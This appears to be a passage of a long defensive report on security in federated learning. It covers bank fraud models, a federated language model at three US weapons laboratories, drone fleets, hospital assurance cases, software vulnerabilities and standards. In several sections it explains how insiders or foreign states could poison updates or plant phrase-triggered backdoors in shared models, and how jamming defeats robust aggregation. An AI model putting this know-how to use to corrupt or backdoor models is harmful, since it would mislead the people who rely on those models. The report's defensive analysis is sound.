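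Waiting before training on recent payments gives victims time to report fraud, but it delays learning about new scams. Banks could use confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the payments that nobody has reported. The training data would then make fraud look more common than it is, so banks would need to adjust the alert threshold. Swift's first experiment suggests that when one bank confirms that an account is a mule, the others could correct the labels on their own payments to it. To guard against insiders, a bank can require a second person to approve changes to fraud labels and have someone else review a sample of closed cases.

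Banks still need secure aggregation or trusted hardware to hide their customer data and transaction volumes from one another, and Swift's planned design used both. These measures make it harder for the server to notice a bad update, so each bank should test every new shared model on its own confirmed frauds and score each type of fraud separately. A red team could also run a test that the prize challenges lacked, in which it opens accounts in a simulated bank and tries to teach the model to ignore them.

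A bank can also keep its own model running alongside the shared one and investigate a payment if either model flags it. Decoys placed at another bank would then affect only the shared model. If each model wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments, the bank could have up to twice as many false alarms to investigate, but the extra work may be justified until the shared model has performed well on real transactions.

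## What threatens federated learning in defence?

A military federation must defend against foreign states, which can spend years recruiting an employee or tampering with software and, unlike criminals who poison a bank's model, don't need to make money from it. Defence also uses federated learning in two very different settings, and each needs its own threat model.

| | Cleared institutions | Field devices |
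|---|---|---|
| Participants | A few laboratories, armed services or allied states | Drones, vehicles and sensors |
| Likely attackers | Insiders, and foreign intelligence services working through them or through software | Enemy forces nearby |
| What they know | Every version of the shared model, if they have access to one participant | Everything stored on a captured device |
| What they can do | Add false documents, alter an update, question or copy the model | Jam links, capture or imitate devices, stage scenes for the cameras |
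| What they want | Classified facts, or a model that fails on chosen questions | A model that misses chosen targets, and knowledge of what it can detect |

### Three weapons laboratories, one language model

The best-documented defence federation connects Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that develop and maintain America's nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Their prototype is called Chandler. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), an NNSA programme director says the agency needs a lasting ability to train models on classified data. Commercial models often answer the laboratories' questions poorly because they weren't trained on that data, and the laboratories can't easily share it with one another.

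*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the laboratories started from Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and later added NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion. Each laboratory trains on its own computers. NVIDIA FLARE, which the Nordic-Baltic health network also uses, then averages the resulting parameters.

The team tested the method on about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from scientific papers posted on arXiv since January 2024, after the Llama models' training data ends. They split the papers three ways. Because the papers are public, the team could also train on all of them together for comparison. The table gives the training times for two passes through the papers.

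| Model | All papers pooled | Federated, eight rounds | Sandia's share only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 28 hours | 15 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | Unfinished | 12 hours |

(The largest model trained on 64 processors and the others on four, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.)

If all three laboratories had matched Sandia's speed and never waited, the federated run for the 8-billion-parameter model would have taken about 15 hours. Carlson does not break down the other 13 hours, but notes that federated times can include waiting in a supercomputer's job queue. Exchanging the weights and waiting for the slowest machine would also add time.

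Carlson's stated reason for using public papers is to compare quality, but his slides give only times. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) also describes a separate project on four open-science supercomputers, which provides some evidence on quality. Each site trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a different kind of chemistry task. After eight rounds, the shared model had a lower error than any site's own model, though the paper reports no comparison with pooled training.

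The weapons laboratories have since moved their system to classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer, and trained models on proprietary data from all three sites. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases* describes the 2025 prototype as already running on classified systems, but Kotevska and colleagues call the experiments with public papers unclassified.

### Failures without an attacker

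The project also provides evidence of how dependable federated learning is when nobody is attacking it. Memory was the first problem, because the server has to hold several copies of the model while it averages them. Carlson says one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 GB in 32-bit numbers, but that figure fits 16-bit numbers, and a 32-bit copy would take about 280 GB. The laboratories and the software's developers have since fixed the memory problem.

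Longer runs also have more chances to fail. Suppose each laboratory completes a round without a fault 98% of the time. The chance that all three complete all eight rounds is then 0.98 to the 24th power, or about 62%. The other 38% of runs have to start again unless the software records its progress, in which case a failure in the 8-billion run loses at most one round, or about three and a half hours. Carlson therefore wants the software to save its state throughout training.

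The third problem is synchronisation. In more complex kinds of training, the server and the laboratories are active only a very small percentage of the time but have to stay in constant contact, which Carlson lists as a source of failures. Kotevska and colleagues add that queues at different supercomputers vary unpredictably and can account for most of a run's length. In simulations based on recorded queues, a method that allows for these delays reached its target accuracy 60% faster than four alternatives. These problems arose between professionally run computing centres on fixed networks, so they are likely to be worse in a fleet of drones.

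### What the weights may carry

A memorandum of understanding between the three laboratories' computing executives allows the weights to leave each site. It sets common rules for managing data and transferring weights, including who may receive them, but it can't establish what the weights contain.

Language models can memorise passages and repeat them when given certain prompts. Sandia Lab News describes preventing this as unfinished work. According to Kotevska and colleagues, surrounding controls and release reviews manage the remaining risk. They also write that nobody has validated a way to measure leakage from shared weights at this scale, or to trace a leak to the participant responsible.

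A shared model can reveal information to the wrong people even if everyone involved has a security clearance, because a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to see everything. An engineer at Livermore might ask the model a question and receive a fact from Los Alamos that she has no authority to look up. The model might also combine facts from two laboratories into an answer that neither laboratory's files contain. A security officer can't decide how to classify the model by reading its 8 billion parameters, as they could with a document.

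Differential privacy fits this problem badly. If it protects each document strongly, with ε = 0.1, but 40 documents describe the same design, the protection for the whole set is only ε = 4 in the simplest case. An outsider who started out 50% sure that the laboratory had trained on those documents could become 98% sure. Participant-level protection would cover the repeated fact, but it is no more practical for three laboratories than for three hospitals.

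The server is another point of exposure because it receives each laboratory's weights separately. Whoever controls it could query Los Alamos's version of the model directly. Secure aggregation would help only a little, since its masks hide little among three participants. The team also considered swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen participant does the averaging. That would remove the permanent central server but let every laboratory see the others' weights in turn. Carlson chose central averaging for the larger models because swarm learning needed too much memory.

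### Insiders and foreign states

An insider who selects training documents or handles the weights could plant a backdoor that, for example, makes the model give a wrong figure only when a question contains a certain phrase. If the model averages updates from three laboratories equally, an insider at one of them could triple the malicious change so that it remains at full strength after averaging.

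Carlson's slides describe averaging and name no defence against poisoning. A weapons laboratory has good reason not to publish its defences, so some may be in place that the public slides omit. The standard robust aggregation rules would offer little help, since Krum tolerates no bad member in a group of three. Filmore goes too far in *Decentralized Defense* by writing that federated learning itself introduces safeguards that help to detect and isolate a compromised participant, because plain averaging has no such safeguards.

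A foreign state could also attack the downloaded model that all three laboratories start from, or the training software they all run. If the model contained a backdoor, every laboratory's copy would have it before the first round of training. Aggregation rules could miss the backdoor because they compare updates, and a flaw in the starting model need not appear in any update. Signatures would show that the download is the file its publisher released, but not that the file is harmless. No public evidence suggests that this has happened to Chandler.

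### Should allied states share a security model?

Allies have different battlefields, weapons and intelligence, which *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) gives as the main reason for them to train models together. No allied governments appear to have published results from a live joint federation, so the case for one is still theoretical.

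RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026), a commentary by Vanessa Geidel, makes that case for the Indo-Pacific. She proposes that Australia and its partners train shared models to detect threats such as cyberattacks, disinformation and suspicious activity at sea. Each state would keep its raw data at home, and none would have to depend on a large technology company. Pacific island states lack the infrastructure to join soon, but Australia could contribute data relevant to them. As evidence that the technique works, Geidel cites a model from Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings that has an 80% success rate in detecting fraud.

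The strongest objection is that Geidel assumes "trusted partners", and trust between states is the hardest thing to secure. A hostile intelligence service would need to penetrate only the least protected member to receive every version of the shared model. It could then adjust its malware until the model failed to detect it, or submit false examples through that member. Geidel discusses neither poisoning nor leakage from updates, and she wrongly states that federated learning anonymises data.

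*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) lists uneven trust among the obstacles to federated learning in coalitions, along with differences in data quality and labelling. Labelling would be especially difficult for disinformation, because governments may disagree about what counts. If one member labelled its domestic critics as foreign propagandists, every other member's model could learn to do the same.

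Allies already run similar risks when they exchange intelligence, and a stolen model would usually reveal less than a stolen archive. Geidel suggests starting with low-risk projects. Malware samples that allies have already reported to one another would be a sensible choice, since a leak would do little harm and any ally could check the labels. But allies could pool these samples without federated learning, so a successful pilot would provide little evidence about whether they could safely train on secrets.

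### Devices the enemy can jam or capture

CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* points out that forward units need AI that keeps working when the enemy jams or cuts their links. A drone can run a trained model without a connection, but it needs one to train a model with others.

In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when devices lose contact. They used small computers on the ground in place of drones and trained them to classify CIFAR10 photographs over ten rounds. From the fifth round, the attacker forced a growing share of the computers off the wireless network, up to 80% of the Raspberry Pis and 60% of the more powerful NVIDIA Jetsons.

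| Devices | Data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Raspberry Pis | Evenly spread | 57.0% | 49.8% |
| Ten Raspberry Pis | Unevenly spread | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| Seven Jetsons | Evenly spread | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Seven Jetsons | Unevenly spread | 76.3% | 68.4% |

Losing devices did more harm when the data was uneven, because a missing device may hold most of the examples of some class. The researchers also removed the two Raspberry Pis with the heaviest concentrations of particular classes, which together held 31% of the images, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. They conclude that this does more damage than losing the same amount of data at random, but they report neither a test of random loss nor the accuracy for the affected classes. They leave repeated trials to future work.

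In another experiment, an impostor used one device's credentials. The server refused the impostor while the real device was connected. After the impostor forced the real device offline, the server accepted the impostor about a minute later, raised no alert and included two of the impostor's updates in the average. Training continued normally, so the test showed that an impostor could join, but not that it could do damage. Sabo and colleagues supplied the credentials themselves rather than stealing them. Their network also lacked an available protection against forced disconnection, and military radios may be harder to disrupt.

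Jamming and capture are more dangerous together, because jamming honest devices increases the captured devices' share of the average. Suppose the enemy controls two drones in a fleet of ten. Krum's guarantee requires more than six participants, so it holds. If the enemy jams four honest drones, only six participants remain and the guarantee fails without any further captures. If it jams six, the two captured drones make up half the remaining fleet, and even a median is unreliable. Virginia Tech has a project on Byzantine attacks in military networks with sporadic connections. The thesis *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption* covers both threats in drone swarms.

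A captured drone also contains the shared model. The enemy can test different camouflage on the model until it stops recognising a vehicle. The enemy may not need a captured drone to corrupt training. If drones learn from the images they collect, the enemy can put out decoys for them to photograph, much as criminals can make harmless payments for a bank's model to learn from.

### Drone trials and their results

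Published drone results come from experiments without an enemy. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), Sherpa.ai tested a platform it sells by dividing public drone images of seven kinds of military object unevenly among four simulated drones. It scored the models by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The best small model scored 53% higher after federated training than after training on one drone's images, and its score was close to that of a model trained on all the images.

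FEDAIR, a project by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, is the nearest thing to a field trial. NATO selected the company for its DIANA innovation programme in February 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers* describes a design in which drones occasionally send selected updates to a computer at platoon or company headquarters. That computer retrains the model and returns it when a connection allows.

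Oracle, which supplied hardware, reports that FEDAIR demonstrated drones and ground units learning together. Scaleout Systems' *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) claims that the software was tested in live exercises, with real drone feeds and federated training across several nodes. Neither company gives accuracy figures, the number of lost connections or the results of any attack. Scaleout also advertises that a drone can keep learning after it loses its signal and merge its update when it reconnects. This avoids the waiting that troubled the weapons laboratories, but a robust aggregation rule may treat an honest update as unusual if it is based on an old model.

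### Which defences suit each setting

Cleared institutions gain most from controlling what enters training and who can use the trained model. Security officers can review documents before training, and the laboratories can restrict the shared model to people authorised to see all the sources behind it. Each laboratory can also plant invented sentences in its training data and, before the model is released, try to make it repeat them. This test can show that the model memorises training text, but can't rule it out.

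Kotevska and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers sign each training program and that every site decide which reviewers it trusts. Three laboratories could also train three more models, each leaving out one laboratory, which would be impractical with thousands of phones. If a suspicious answer disappears only when Los Alamos is left out, investigators would know to examine that laboratory's contribution. At 28 hours a run, this test would take about three and a half days for the 8-billion-parameter model. It works only if a tester happens to ask the question that triggers the answer.

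In the field, one army usually owns all the devices, so it has less need to hide updates from its own server. The server can then inspect every update and cap its size. It can also use FLTrust, because headquarters can keep a trusted set of images that its analysts have labelled. The set would have to include new terrain and equipment, or FLTrust would reject updates from drones that had photographed them.

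The server should also refuse to combine updates when too few devices report. In the fleet of ten with two captured drones, it would wait for at least seven updates before running Krum. An enemy could then stop training by jamming enough drones, but the drones could keep flying with the last good model. Using that model is usually safer than accepting a corrupted one, although it becomes less useful as the enemy changes its equipment.

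Sabo and colleagues suggest using hardware attestation to guard against impostors, but did not test it. Attestation can stop a copied credential from working on another machine if the key stays inside the original chip. It would not detect a drone captured intact, which would still run approved software while its captors chose what its camera saw. A commander can cancel the credentials of any drone known to be missing. If a drone reappears after an unexplained absence, the server can hold back its updates until someone has inspected the drone. Where links fail every few minutes, however, this rule would also exclude many uncompromised drones. Units that recover their drones after each flight could avoid this problem by collecting updates only at base.

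## What evidence should precede deployment?

Before anyone relies on a federated model, its builders should be able to show that they took the right precautions and that the precautions worked. Suppose ten hospitals want to train a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Each step of the project can leave a record, but no single record would reveal every kind of failure.

| Step | Record it leaves | Who can check it | A failure it would miss |
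|---|---|---|---|
| Written threat model | Dated, signed list of the attackers and faults the hospitals planned for | Every member and any auditor | An attacker nobody thought of |
| Admission | Contract, certificates and named contacts for each hospital | The other members | An intruder who breaks in later |
| Local data checks | Signed results and a hash of the dataset | The hospital's staff, or an auditor on site | Wrong values that look plausible |
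| Code review and signing | Reviewers' comments and the hash of the approved program | Anyone with the code | A flaw in other software that the program relies on |
| Simulation under attack | Settings and all results, including bad ones | Anyone, if the test data is public | An attack nobody simulated |
| Testing at every site | Errors and number of cases at each hospital | Each hospital, for its own figures | A backdoor, or a labelling error that all ten share |
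| Release | Signed hash of the model, approved uses and known limits | Anyone who receives the model | Use outside those limits |
| Monitoring | Monthly errors and alerts at each hospital | Each hospital, and an auditor who compares them | Missed cases that nobody diagnoses later |
| Rollback | Stored earlier versions and the result of a rehearsal | The server's operator and the hospitals | A fault that the earlier version shares |

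The threat model has to be written first because it determines which later results count as a pass. If hospitals wrote it after simulating attacks, they could leave out the attacks that succeeded.

### Checking data that stays put

Research on federated learning tends to assume that the data is ready for training. In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), Sikha Pentyala of the University of Washington Tacoma says that current algorithms deal almost entirely with training, although data scientists spend much of their time cleaning data. The British-American prize challenges avoided this problem because every participant's data came from the same distribution, in an agreed format, with no invalid or poisoned records.

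In a real federation, each hospital has to check its own records, using a shared program that reports only summaries. The program can look for missing values, duplicates, impossible readings and an unusual share of positive labels. It should not report very small counts, which could identify a patient.

A range check would catch the wrong glucose units but not every mix-up. *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one party whose first column is age and another whose first column is weight. A 70-year-old and a 70-kilogram patient both pass a check for values between 0 and 120. Comparing averages across hospitals works better. If the first column averages 52 at nine hospitals and 78 at the tenth, someone at the tenth should check the file, though the hospital may simply treat older patients.

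Each hospital can record hashes of its data before and after formatting, along with the formatting program it used. An auditor at the hospital could then rerun the program and compare the hashes to confirm how the hospital prepared its records.

A hospital whose data fails these checks has to correct its records before joining, whether the cause is malice or carelessness. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns that it is hard to exclude anyone fairly during training, because the two are difficult to tell apart.

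### Flaws in the software itself

All ten hospitals run the same training program, so independent reviewers should read it and sign its hash. Each hospital should then check its copy against that hash before running it.

A flaw disclosed in August 2026 in vantage6, an open-source system that institutions use to analyse data without pooling it, shows how review can go wrong. Developers submit programs to a vantage6 store for approval. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-73652* (2026), one developer could alter another's entry during review, leading reviewers and sites to trust a different program from the one submitted. The flaw affected version 5.0.2 and earlier, and no fix was available on 13 August. A hospital could still detect the switch if the original developer sent it the program's hash by another route.

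Two months earlier, Tenable's *CVE-2026-54533* (2026) had described a vantage6 flaw that could let a malicious program access other programs' files. Version 5.0.0 fixed it, and sites that couldn't upgrade could restrict which programs they ran. A site that upgraded to 5.0.0 in June would still have had the flaw disclosed in August, so one security review before launch isn't enough.

NVIDIA FLARE, which the Nordic-Baltic health network and the American weapons laboratories use, had two serious flaws in versions before 2.7.2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates the first at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Someone without an account could bypass access controls in the software's dashboard, and the possible consequences include altered data. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of it by 29 April, the day after disclosure. The second, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186*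 (2026) rates at 8.8, could let an attacker run code. An attacker who can run code on the server can replace the model directly, without having to craft an update that gets past Krum or a size cap.

Some software flaws may never be fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) reports a flaw in the FedML platform, up to version 0.8.9, and says the vendor did not respond when contacted. A consortium should find out who maintains the software before committing to it.

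General-purpose tools need the same attention. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) reports that in August CISA added a flaw in MLflow, a tool for recording machine-learning experiments, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. If a federation keeps its training records in such a tool, an intruder might be able to alter the evidence as well as the model. The hospitals should therefore keep an inventory of every component and its version, check it regularly against new advisories, and store signed copies of important records elsewhere.

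### Simulated attacks and real hospitals

Testing usually starts on one organisation's computers. *Experiences Building Enterprise-Level Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning to Power AI for Science* (Li, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages its authors have seen at Argonne National Laboratory. A team defines the problem and simulates the federation locally. The real sites then test their connections with small synthetic or public datasets before training on private data. If the model performs poorly, the team returns to an earlier stage, most often the simulation.

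The Argonne team describes simulation as a way to check the training logic, tune the settings and try out new algorithms. A federation that expects bad participants should also simulate attacks on the model. Each of the ten hospitals can play the attacker in turn, and so can each of the 45 possible pairs. With six kinds of attack, that makes 330 training runs. One kind should be an honest mistake, such as reversed labels, and another should target the chosen aggregation rule, since weak attacks make any defence look good. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse" contest in which defences built for the newest attacks may perform differently against simpler ones. The tests should therefore include old attacks as well as new ones, and the hospitals should repeat the tests when researchers publish a stronger attack.

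These results apply only to the program that the hospitals simulated. According to the Argonne team, many software platforms require extensive code changes between simulation and deployment. If a programmer accidentally dropped the size cap while making those changes, the simulated results would not apply to the deployed system. Repeating a few attacks with public data during the connection tests would expose the omission before any patient records were used.

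The trained model then needs testing at every hospital, because an average can hide a local failure. Suppose the hospitals agree that the model may miss at most 10% of collapsed lungs. If it misses 4% at nine hospitals and 40% at the tenth, and all have the same number of cases, the overall miss rate is 7.6% and the model appears to pass.

Testing each site separately takes many cases. Suppose the limit is a 10% miss rate. A model that misses exactly 10% has a 5.2% chance of getting 28 out of 28 cases right, so a hospital with only 28 cases can't be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, even if the model misses none. With 100 cases, the hospital can have that confidence if the model misses no more than four.

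Good models will sometimes fail a test this strict. A model that misses only 2% of cases at every hospital still has about a 41% chance of failing at one or more of the ten. The hospitals should decide in advance how to respond to a failure, for example with a single retest on a larger set of new scans. Otherwise they might keep retesting until the model passes.

### Fact sheets for federated training

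A fact sheet gathers these records in one document. IBM researchers proposed the format for AI services, and Baracaldo and colleagues from IBM and the German research institute fortiss adapted it to federated learning.

The project owner first sets out the aggregation rule, training settings, data format and a list of yes-or-no checks. During training, the server and each participant add signed entries to a shared ledger. Both sides record every exchange. For example, when the server sends a model to a hospital, the server logs the model it sent and the hospital logs the model it received. Software then compares the entries with the list and puts a green tick beside each check that passes. An auditor can start from the ticked list and look up the evidence behind any tick.

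Baracaldo and colleagues built a prototype for German cities that sort citizens' suggestions into categories. The sample entries in its ledger describe five participants, ten rounds and the Krum rule. One participant attests to 703 training texts, and the model is 43.7% accurate at round 2. Another entry names the aggregation program where it should name the data-loading program. This is probably a copying error in the paper, but protecting a ledger from tampering does not ensure that its entries are correct.

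Most entries are also participants' statements about themselves. A signature shows who claimed to have 703 texts, which helps to assign blame if the number is false. To check the number, an auditor has to count the texts at the participant's site. *FederatedTrust* (2023) notes that even when the documentation is complete, every participant still has to make sure that the model is built as described. The sheet should also leave out sensitive information about participants, which limits what an outside reader can verify.

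### An assurance case for ten hospitals

An assurance case is an argument that the facts recorded in a fact sheet justify a decision. Baracaldo and colleagues cite Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* for the usual structure, a tree with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

For the hypothetical chest X-ray model, the top claim might be that version 1 is reliable enough to use as a second reader at the ten hospitals for the next 12 months. Reliable enough would mean that it misses no more than 10% of collapsed lungs at any hospital, even if one hospital's contribution to training was bad. Patient privacy would need a separate case.

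| Subclaim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The training labels are right at every hospital | Local data checks; specialists relabel 200 random scans per hospital without seeing the original labels | A few deliberate changes |
| Everyone ran the approved program | Matching hashes, signed logs from both sides and a software inventory | Undisclosed software flaws |
| One bad hospital can't push the miss rate above 10% anywhere | Sixty simulations, in which each hospital carries out six attacks | Attacks nobody simulated |
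| The finished model misses no more than 10% at each hospital | Tests at each hospital on at least 100 collapsed lungs kept out of training | Backdoors, and later changes in patients or scanners |

The other subclaims are still needed alongside the fourth, because ordinary test scans don't contain an attacker's trigger, and if a hospital's labels are wrong, its test results are wrong too.

The evidence for the first subclaim is useful for detecting careless labelling. If specialists disagree with no more than four of the 200 labels sampled at a hospital, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its labels are wrong. However, they would probably not recognise sabotage. If an insider had reversed 30 of 3,000 labels, the sample would contain about two of them on average, which would look like ordinary mistakes.

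The third subclaim has the weakest support. It covers anything a malicious hospital might do, but its evidence covers only six attacks, and a real attacker could design a new one after reading about the defences. More simulations would reduce this gap but not eliminate it.

The hospitals could instead rely less on the subclaim by restricting how they use the model. If a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the model's answer, a backdoor that makes the model miss a collapsed lung leaves the patient with the same care they would have had without the model. That argument would fail if a hospital later used the model to decide which scans to read first. The hospitals would then need a new assurance case, even though the model hadn't changed.

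Reviewers should also look for any single fault that could undermine several branches. If the logs, simulations and site tests all passed through the same server, an intruder on that server could falsify the evidence for three subclaims. Each hospital should therefore keep its own copy of its test results and compare it with the published version.

No real federation in health, finance or defence appears to have published a complete assurance case. The Federated Tumor Segmentation study came close to supplying the evidence for one, with case numbers for each hospital, open-source software and an account of the errors at Site 48. It did not test resistance to deliberate attacks or argue that its results supported a specific clinical use.

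### Removing a bad participant

If the hospitals find out after release that one of them trained on wrong labels, they should first stop using the model or return to an earlier version that didn't include that hospital. They can do this quickly if they have rehearsed it. They then need a new model without that hospital's influence.

Saved copies of the shared model, called checkpoints, help if an attack or error began late in training. A network with 11 million parameters takes up about 44 MB, so saving a copy from each of 500 rounds takes only 22 GB. If an intruder entered at round 400, the hospitals can restore the copy from just before and repeat the last 100 rounds. But a hospital with wrong labels has usually affected every round, so the only clean copy is the starting model.

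Subtracting the bad hospital's past updates doesn't work, because the other hospitals' updates were partly reactions to them. In the glucose example, suppose each of the nine correct hospitals moves the weight 3% of the way towards 1 in every round. The shared weight settles at 0.08, where the tenth hospital's downward pull cancels the upward pull of the other nine. After 500 rounds, subtracting everything the tenth contributed leaves a weight of about 12.4, when the correct weight is 1.

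The nine hospitals could remove the tenth and continue training from 0.08. They would need 96 rounds to get within 0.05 of the right answer, compared with 99 if they restarted from zero, so keeping the spoiled model would save only three rounds. It would save more if the fault were milder, but in a deep network some of the bad hospital's influence, such as a backdoor, might survive the extra training.

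FedRecover, the repair method that Khan and colleagues tested, estimates what the honest participants would have sent if the bad one had never joined. In the glucose example, an honest hospital sent an update of 0.030 when the weight was 0 and 0.0276 when it was 0.08. The server can infer that the update shrinks by 0.03 for each unit of weight. If the repaired model reaches a weight of 0.5, the server estimates an update of 0.015 without asking the hospital to train again. This estimate is exact for a model with one weight. In a deep network the relationship is not linear, so errors build up unless the hospitals sometimes send fresh updates.

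That may explain why, in Khan and colleagues' tests, FedRecover almost fully repaired the model for easy digits but fell well short on photographs. Another drawback is that keeping every update for the ten hospitals would take 220 GB on top of the checkpoints. Stolen updates could also expose patients' data. With secure aggregation, the server never has individual updates to store.

Retraining from scratch is the better choice for most small federations. If each round takes 20 minutes, 500 rounds take about a week. The signed logs can then show that the removed hospital took no part in the retraining, which is easier to verify than an estimate of its past influence. Retraining is less practical for phones, because many of the original devices may no longer be available.

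A consortium that can't wait a week for a replacement model could train ten spares before release, each leaving out a different hospital's data. This takes about ten times as much computing as the main run, but a replacement is ready as soon as the consortium identifies one bad member. Any replacement needs the full set of site tests before use. If the removed hospital plans to keep using the model, its test result deserves particular attention, because the replacement was trained without its patients' data.

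## Which technical standards cover federated training?

An assurance case is more convincing if outsiders wrote the criteria it has to meet. The ten hospitals in the X-ray example set their own limit on missed cases, and another consortium could choose a looser one. Standards bodies have published several documents that might supply common criteria. Some cover federated learning and others cover AI security in general, and they differ widely in how much they require.

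### Guides, requirements and certificates

The main verb usually shows how binding a rule is. The table illustrates this with invented rules about capping updates.

| Type of document | Typical rule | What a federation shows by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | The server may cap the size of each update | It chose one of several reasonable methods |
| Recommended practice | The server should cap the size of each update | It used the method the standards body prefers |
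| Requirement standard | The server shall cap the size of each update | It met a fixed demand, by its own account |
| Certification scheme | An approved auditor confirms that the server caps each update | Somebody independent checked |

A requirement standard is still voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Certification also needs rules that two auditors would judge the same way, such as "The server shall cap each update at length 1.5." A rule like "The server shall withstand attacks" would first have to specify the attacks and how much accuracy the model may lose.

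IEEE has published three guides to federated learning and one recommended practice. Two documents from NIST, the American standards institute, and a new international standard from ISO and IEC also give guidance rather than set requirements. ETSI, a European standards institute, has one standard that sets requirements for AI security, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has two that set requirements for federated systems. ITU calls its standards Recommendations even when they contain requirements. None of these documents is a certification scheme.

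### The IEEE family

The series began with 3652.1, a guide to architecture (IEEE, 2020). It defines federated learning, divides it into categories, and matches each to suitable uses. It also covers performance evaluation and regulatory requirements.

Following a standard architecture is weak evidence of privacy. In a white paper linked to the same working group, IEEE says the purpose of federated learning is to use data without exchanging it directly and without letting any party infer another's private information. A federation could follow the architecture exactly and still leak records through its updates, because of gradient inversion.

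IEEE 2986, a recommended practice on privacy and security, is the document that most directly addresses the threats in this field. The board approved it in December 2023, and IEEE published it in April 2024. IEEE (2024) lists it as active. Its four parts cover malicious and non-malicious failures, requirements for the system and its participants, defences and recovery from faults, and risk evaluation. Including non-malicious failures is useful because a hospital that uses the wrong glucose units needs attention as much as an attacker does.

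According to a fuller description from IEEE (2024), the 57-page document also defines a framework for assessing how well a defence works under various settings. Several reviews of the research have criticised studies for testing defences in ways that cannot be compared, and the framework could help with this. But suppose one federation of banks loses 2 points of accuracy when a member flips its labels, and another loses 20 under an attack designed to defeat its aggregation rule. The first has the better score but faced a much weaker attack, and IEEE's description contains nothing that would settle whether either result is good enough.

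The same description leaves users responsible for complying with privacy and security law. It also describes the adversarial attacks in 2986 as "examples", so a federation shouldn't treat them as a complete list.

IEEE published 3187, the *Guide for Framework for Trustworthy Federated Machine Learning*, in December 2024 (IEEE, 2024). It sets out principles, requirements for each principle and each kind of participant, methods for meeting those requirements, and guidance for various uses. The working group wanted to balance privacy, security, performance and efficiency, to allow supervision over a system's whole life, and to make results explainable. IEEE (2024) describes the aim as "credible, practical, and controllable" guidance for federated learning and other privacy technologies.

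IEEE's public description of 3187 divides the requirements by role but does not list the duties of a participant or a server's operator. It also gives no measurable threshold for robustness, such as the share of bad participants that a federation must tolerate. Any threshold in the guide itself would still be advice, so a bank whose model fell short of it could not be in breach unless its contract made the guide binding.

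In February 2026, IEEE approved the development of P3975, *Standard for Federated Machine Learning Systems for Trusted Joint Data Analytics*. It will define the responsibilities of four roles: local participant, intermediate service provider, central coordinator and management service provider. If a consortium hires one company to run its server and another to manage its accounts, these definitions may help members determine which company to hold responsible if an intruder gets in. However, the standard is for connected industrial machines, so hospitals and banks would have to adapt it.

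The newest finished document is IEEE 3127, the guide to blockchain-based federated learning, published in April 2025. IEEE (2025) intends it to make training easier to audit and trace. The guide includes guidelines for evaluating these systems' security, privacy and performance. IEEE also envisages data owners being able to permit the use of their data, withdraw permission and possibly sell the data. Withdrawing permission is harder to carry out than to record, because removing the influence of a hospital's data usually means retraining the model.

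All four documents are active but may be out of date, because IEEE can leave a standard unrevised for ten years before it becomes inactive. The 2020 guide could therefore remain active until 2030 without a change. The two documents from 2024 took 37 and 30 months from project approval to publication, and IEEE lists no current projects for the working groups behind them. A federation that uses IEEE 2986 to plan its tests should therefore add recent attacks, such as the uncoordinated attack that Mouri and colleagues published in 2026.

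### ITU and the mobile networks

ITU's *Requirement and framework of trustworthy federated machine learning based service* (F.748.35, 2024) treats trust as a matter of system design. It attributes many problems to participants' lack of trust in one another while they index data, compute and exchange parameters. To address this, it specifies extra components for these steps, with separate ones for the server, which it calls the coordinator, and for the participants. It suggests a distributed ledger as one way to store shared records. An appendix lists the factors that affect trust, starting with the dataset. ITU's summary of the document mentions no measure of how much harm a bad participant may do.

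The second Recommendation, ITU's M.3387, *Management requirements for federated machine learning systems* (2024), deals with running such systems. It claims that merging users' data from several sources to build a model is "considered to be illegal under the current regulatory frameworks", and the IEEE white paper contains almost the same sentence. The claim is too sweeping, because organisations can lawfully pool data in many circumstances, and a consortium should not cite either document as legal authority.

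The O-RAN Alliance's *Data Privacy Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (2025) considers federated learning as one of several ways to protect data in mobile radio networks, and discusses how to audit that protection. It is a research report, so equipment makers don't have to conform to it.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

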